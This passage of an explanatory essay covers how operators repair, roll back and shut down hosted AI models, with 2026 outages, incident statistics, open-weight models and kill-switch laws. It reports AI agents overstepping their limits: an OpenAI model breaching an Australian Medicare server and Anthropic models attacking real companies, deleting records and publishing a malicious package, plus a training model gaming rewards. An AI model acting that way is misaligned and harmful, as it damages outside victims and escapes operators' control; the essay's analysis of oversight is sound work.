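- On 16 April, it added a standing instruction to keep answers short. This made Claude's programming worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The instruction about length had gone through several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only when they used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time. Changing standing instructions can fix a fault quickly, as OpenAI did in 2025, but it can introduce one just as quickly, and the side effects can be hard to predict. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

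The bug that made Claude forgetful got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Many Anthropic employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the engineers looking for it, who took more than a week to confirm the cause. Because Claude Code runs on users' own computers, Anthropic delivered the repair in a new version. Copies that hadn't updated presumably kept the bug, as in a replicated failure.

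These faults lasted between 4 and 34 days. Anthropic had promised better tests after the 2025 bugs, and in 2026 it again credited users with making the repairs possible. The new tests may well have caught other faults that never became public, but user complaints were still essential for detecting this kind of failure.

### What Microsoft's incident records add

Two studies from Microsoft cover many more failures than the companies' public accounts. Chen and colleagues examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, including its service for OpenAI's models, from June 2020 to February 2024. They drew general statistics from hundreds of thousands of records and closely read a smaller set of severe incidents to sort them by symptom, cause and remedy. Microsoft did not allow them to publish exact incident counts.

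Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. The automatic monitors also raised more false alarms for AI services, at 11.0% against 3.8%. AI incidents took about 70% longer to mitigate on average. The comparison is a little unfair to AI because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and new services of any kind tend to have immature monitoring.

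In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the service ran without errors but gave invalid results. Most of these incidents involved poor answers, and in the rest, filters let harmful text through or blocked harmless text. A symptom such as gibberish could have several causes, including a worn-out chip.

| How the incident ended | Share of severe AI incidents |
|---|---|
| Improvised remedy, such as blocking or slowing a user | 22.4% |
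| The service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Corrected or changed settings | 13.0% |
| More machines, restarts or rerouted traffic | 12.1% |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Corrected code | 7.6% |

Engineers corrected code or settings in about a fifth of these incidents, close to the share that Ghosh and colleagues found in Teams. By this measure, repairing an AI service looks much like repairing any other. The 10% of incidents that needed outside action are an exception to the pattern in which one repair fixes the service for all users. In some of them, Microsoft's engineers could only advise customers to reword their requests or switch to a more stable model.

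The second study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, examines incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs many AI models, including versions of Llama. Five engineers sorted all 156 severe incidents by cause. A second round of labelling on 31 of them agreed with the first in about 90% of cases.

Monitoring detected 115 of the incidents (74%) before customers reported them. The software that runs the models caused 60% of the incidents, mostly because requests took too long or machines ran out of resources. Faulty infrastructure caused another 20%. Engineers needed a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, in 44 incidents (28%). In 75 (48%), they only watched the system until the problem ended.

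All but six of the incidents (96%) stayed within one endpoint, the network address through which customers reach a particular model. That suggests the outages in the news, which take down many models at once, are unusual. But a quarter of the smaller incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. The study links the longest delays to hotfixes, which engineers had to check before release.

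Invalid answers made up only about 3% of these 156 incidents. The two studies cover different services and sort incidents differently, so this doesn't show that bad answers had become rarer. Both also include only problems that somebody noticed and rated as serious. Anthropic's first bug affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks before complaints rose, and a similar bug that stayed small might never have been recorded as an incident.

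### Claude and Gemini outages in 2026

Hosted models had many outages in 2026. The table lists some of the main ones, with the causes their operators gave at the time.

| Start | Service | Length | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Claude | 2 h 49 min | None |
| 4 May | Gemini | 4 days 2 h, with higher error rates | Too little database capacity, and software bugs |
| 10 June | Gemini | 7 h 5 min | Overloaded database |
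| 5 August | Claude | about 9 h | None |
| 24 August | Claude | 2 h 46 min | None |
| 22 September | Claude | 1 h 20 min | None |
| 29 September | Claude | 59 min | None |

Google published causes for both of its outages, and both involved databases. Google (2026) attributed the errors in May to a shortage of database resources and bugs in its applications. The outage on 10 June came from an overloaded database that held information about the tools Gemini can use (Google, 2026). According to CRN, the database's index placed many similar entries together, so requests piled up on a few machines. Engineers ended the outage by spreading the load over more of the database's machines, according to a Google statement relayed in UCSB's *Google Gemini Service Disruption* (2026), a university notice to staff and students.

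In June, people couldn't use the model because the app around it couldn't load its list of tools. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the model itself was at fault. The app might still have answered many simple questions if Google had built it to work without tools when the list was missing.

Simons (2026), in *Gemini not working for you?*, reported that five and a half hours into the outage, Google was still looking for the cause and had no workaround to offer. Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. Google's preliminary report gives seven hours and five minutes, but CRN, citing a Google incident report, says full restoration took almost 15 hours.

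Anthropic published less about its outages. McNeal (2026), in *Is Claude down for you?*, followed the 5 August outage from about 3 AM Eastern time until all models were back around noon, but could not give a cause. Haranas lists Claude's August outages among the year's ten biggest cloud outages.

The status notices show how long diagnosis and repair took. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that engineers had found the cause of the 24 August outage 37 minutes after the errors began. Repairing it took more than two hours longer. In an outage a month later, described in a notice with the same title, Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), engineers had the cause within 27 minutes. Fable and Mythos were working normally after about 45 minutes, but Opus 5 needed another half hour. The models evidently shared only part of their infrastructure, so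 they failed together but recovered at different times.

According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), engineers brought the original errors on 29 September under control after 36 minutes, and people could mostly continue their existing conversations. A second fault still prevented many from signing in or starting a new chat for another 23 minutes, and Anthropic asked people who were already signed in not to sign out. It warned that it might not have saved some messages sent during the outage.

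Ordinary rollbacks worked well in some other cases. On 15 January, Microsoft reversed a configuration change that had disrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, and said the problem was resolved 42 minutes after acknowledging it, CRN reports.

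## Stopping a hosted model that is causing harm

The repairs to Copilot, Claude and Gemini restored service, but when a hosted model is harming people, its operator may have to withdraw the service. Developers now run models as agents, programs in which a model acts on other computers by running commands, filling in forms or sending messages. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations.

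The argument that an operator can stop such a model quickly has four steps:

1. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a fault in one copy's weights is in all of them.
2. An operator runs many copies at once, so many may misbehave in the same period.
3. Every copy of a hosted model runs on servers its developer chose, and it can't take another step without them.
4. The operator can therefore stop every copy with one decision.

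A test by Anthropic supports the first step. Anthropic re-created one of its 2026 incidents as a simulation and ran the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, many times. The model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Copies of the same model can still behave differently. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack on its own, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued.

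If other companies also sell access to a model, its developer may need them to act too before the model is stopped everywhere. In September 2025, one of Anthropic's fixes reached all customers of Amazon's service two days after it had reached everyone on Google's.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers give people controlled access to a model, preferably through a cloud service, instead of software that runs on their own machines. His aim was to limit dangerous uses and keep people from modifying the model, but the same arrangement lets a developer withdraw it. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) then applied incident response methods to models whose dangers appear only after release. Their process starts with preparation, followed by monitoring, execution and recovery.

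A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), lists possible corrections, from restricting particular users to shutting the model down. The developer should decide beforehand what would justify each step, and keep continuous logs. Central repair also requires the operator's monitoring and controls to keep working.

Engineers can shut down a hosted model once they know it is causing harm, and find out why afterwards. Fastly's engineers, by contrast, had to find the customer setting that triggered their outage before they could disable it.

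### Counting the harm

A simple formula shows how much the speed of the response matters:

harm = (copies running × harmful acts per copy-hour × hours until stopped) + effects already set in motion

If 100,000 copies of a model are running and each commits one harmful act per 1,000 hours on average, together they commit 100 an hour.

| Time until the copies stop | Comparable case | Harmful acts |
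|---|---|---|
| 49 minutes | Fastly's recovery in 2021 | about 82 |
| 24 hours | Rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 | 2,400 |
| 14 days | A fault nobody notices for two weeks | 33,600 |

The figure in the middle row is calculated as if every copy runs until the end of the day. In a rollback, engineers replace copies in batches, and doing this at a steady pace would halve the number of harmful acts to 1,200. They could also cut off access first and load the older model afterwards, which would end the harmful acts within minutes but leave users without a service for the rest of the day.

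If a hosted model carries out 100 harmful acts an hour, and its operator takes 14 days to notice the fault and another 49 minutes to stop it, noticing one day sooner prevents 2,400 acts, while halving the 49 minutes prevents about 41.

The last term in the formula covers harm that continues after the model stops, such as a thief's later use of a password the model exposed. If each of the 82 acts leads to two more harms on average, that adds 164 harms. Stopping the model sooner also reduces this number, because it commits fewer acts.

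The formula counts an unwanted booking as much as a break-in at a hospital. It also assumes a steady rate, but a latent fault might do nothing for months and then cause thousands of harmful acts in an hour.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

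The model had trouble finding the figures. Early on 19 June it turned to the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server. It retrieved internal files, login credentials and statistics, and wrote its own files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI controlled the model throughout, but did not know about the breach for weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The team was reviewing billions of past runs, a search that began after OpenAI agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

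On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in their server on 15 September. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to give a full account. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

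OpenAI had also written in its email that there was no evidence the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. The difference matters because an agency that knows its credentials have been copied can replace them before anyone uses them.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

The Hugging Face break-in also led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

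Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found evidence that the company was real. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

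| Incident (2026) | Break-in | Discovery by the operator | First notice to victims | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

Anthropic's runs each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so they had ended long before anyone at the company noticed the break-ins. Each attack lasted as long as its task because no one decided to stop the model. Outside defenders can also end an attack. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face intrusion only well after the threat had been contained.

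Anthropic was slow to discover the harm, but it acted quickly once it started looking. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the first day of the review, and identified the first three incidents the next day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it later paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic could do all this alone because it controlled the models, which supports the fourth step of the argument.

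In these incidents, the models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards and Anthropic had told them to attack something, so the incidents can't show how often released models attack outsiders. The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 reviewed. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the attacks.

### Damage that a shutdown leaves behind

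The malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI was available for about an hour before PyPI's security software removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. If Anthropic had shut down every copy of Claude right after the upload, the package would still have been on PyPI.

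A shutdown also can't restore the records that Opus 4.7 deleted or make exposed passwords secret again. The provider can stop the model in one place, but each victim has to examine its own systems, replace its credentials and restore lost data from a backup, if it has one. CrowdStrike's customers similarly had to repair their own computers. In July, Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organisations, and neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

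Even small actions can be hard for the operator to undo. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, discussed an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. Someone who controlled the booking system would have had to put the customer back.

Operators can make this work easier by recording what their agents do in outside systems and promptly giving victims the details. A victim with a complete list of the files an agent opened can repair its system faster than one that has to reconstruct the attack.

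### When the older version shares the fault

A rollback helps only if the earlier version didn't have the same defect. Microsoft had no good version ready to send in November 2026 because the defect had been in its software for months. A model's harmful behavior can also persist through several versions.

Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.7 would have brought back a model that had attacked a target even after identifying it in its written reasoning as a real company. The newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, but still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. Anthropic called this rate concerning, though it was unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour outside tests. In this case a newer version was probably safer than an older one, but neither was a complete repair.

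Anthropic looked for the origin of the faulty reasoning in Mythos 5 and found no single cause. An operator in that position can't fix the model by removing one source of the problem and training it again.

Rollbacks work better when engineers notice a fault early. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and the resulting version, which no customer depended on. It returned to a copy saved before the problem began and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the same habit again.

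An operator can also limit what a model can do, whichever version is running. After the Australian breaches, OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. This removes the models' route to other people's servers but doesn't correct their behaviour.

### The cost of withdrawing a model

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Some users who had built their work around GPT-4o or become attached to its manner protested. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying users, and it returned within days. Developers who used GPT-4o in their own programs kept access throughout.

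OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to make way for a model it considered better, so it could reverse the decision at little risk. An operator that withdraws a dangerous model may face the same protests and have to resist them. The users who complain may even like the fault, as many liked the flattering version that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to the company. This time it gave users two weeks' notice, which an operator can't do in an emergency shutdown.

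The operator must also decide before it knows whether an alarm is real. Suppose a million people use the model in the earlier example, and there is a 10% chance that it is committing 2,400 harmful acts a day. Shutting it down for a day prevents 240 acts on average, but a million people lose the model for that day. The shutdown is worthwhile if one harmful act is worse than about 4,200 people losing the model for a day. Preventing break-ins at hospitals would easily justify it, but preventing unwanted gym bookings would not.

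Operators have a self-interested reason to wait. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles to correcting a deployed model. A developer that withdraws its model alone may lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same fault. Narrower measures disrupt users less and give operators less reason to delay. If the harm comes from an agent's access to the internet, the operator can turn off that access and leave the model available for writing or translation.

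### Open-weight models

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run. After publishing them, the developer can remove them from its download page and offer a corrected version, but it can't change or delete copies on other people's machines. O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposals to models whose developers control access, because most of the restrictions they propose can't be enforced on open models.

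The problem resembles the PHP flaws of October 2026, when each site's owner or hosting company had to install the fix. But most website owners wanted that fix, whereas someone who uses a model to break into computers has no reason to replace it with a safer one and can retrain it to remove its developer's restrictions.

Suppose the 100,000 copies in the example are separate installations, and their owners replace a tenth of the remaining copies each day. The copies would commit 2,400 harmful acts on the first day, 2,160 on the second, and about 24,000 in total, ten times as many as if one operator had stopped them all after a day. If the owners of 5,000 copies never replaced them, those copies would commit 120 harmful acts a day for as long as they ran.

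Some central control over open-weight models remains in practice. The largest ones need expensive chips, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can replace a faulty model for all its customers. This helps with accidental faults but does not stop someone who runs a private copy to do harm.

Withdrawing a dangerous hosted model also achieves less if people can soon download an equally capable one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best publicly available hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A hosted model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

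The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the developers' best private models may be further ahead.

If a hosted model is dangerous because it is very good at finding security holes, withdrawing it might keep most people from getting that ability for a few months. If the danger comes from a fault in how its developer trained it, an open-weight model with the same benchmark score may not have that fault.

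### The case for open weights

Supporters of open models see central control as a danger in itself. In a 2024 letter, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that open models would be safer because many outsiders could examine them, and that they would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Meta had a commercial interest in this view, since it was releasing its own open-weight models at the time. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends the letter as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta releases open models.

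The Anthropic incidents lend some support to the argument about checking. In July, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in its models. After a fuller study, it concluded in September that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing. Outsiders couldn't have tested the internal research model because they didn't have its weights. Anthropic gave METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access for a separate investigation, but the public still depends on the company's willingness to grant such access.

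Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, emphasises ownership. His examples include speech models for te reo Māori, built by a New Zealand broadcaster, and a model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves on a farmer's phone, even without a signal. These projects didn't need a large company's permission. No operator can withdraw their models the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and an outage at Anthropic or Google wouldn't stop them.

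Some AI models don't need to run on a few companies' servers. A model that recognises leaf diseases hardly needs an emergency shutdown, and its users gain a lot from having their own copy. The case for this is weaker for models that can break into computer systems. Outside researchers may find a fault in such a model sooner, but they can't remove the fault from copies whose owners want to keep it.

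Developers don't have to choose at the start between hosting a model and releasing its weights. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), also on Lambert's list, treats openness as a matter of degree. A developer could host a model for several months before publishing the weights, so that it could still repair the model centrally while the first large group of users discovered its faults.

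### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest powers to stop a model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

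The Commission began with a milder measure. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but sets no threshold at which they must switch a model off. A provider of a high-risk system, such as software that selects job applicants, must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it if the provider has reason to think it breaks the act's rules. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into other regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

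In the United States, no federal law requires developers to be able to shut down their models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, with New York's and Illinois's taking effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws' main subjects as transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. A developer may therefore have to report a dangerous incident to a state without having a specific duty to withdraw the model.

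Several proposals would change this. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when Lieu was seeking a vote before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that senators were negotiating a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

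Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off or when its use would be justified. An order against one model, for example, might stop thousands of unrelated businesses that rely on it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures. That worry is reasonable because in December 2025 Cloudflare's engineers caused an outage by using a familiar kill switch in a new situation.

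Even a well-tested order would affect only the copies that a company controls. A developer ordered to stop an open-weight model could turn off its own servers and delete its download page, but people who already had the weights could keep running them.
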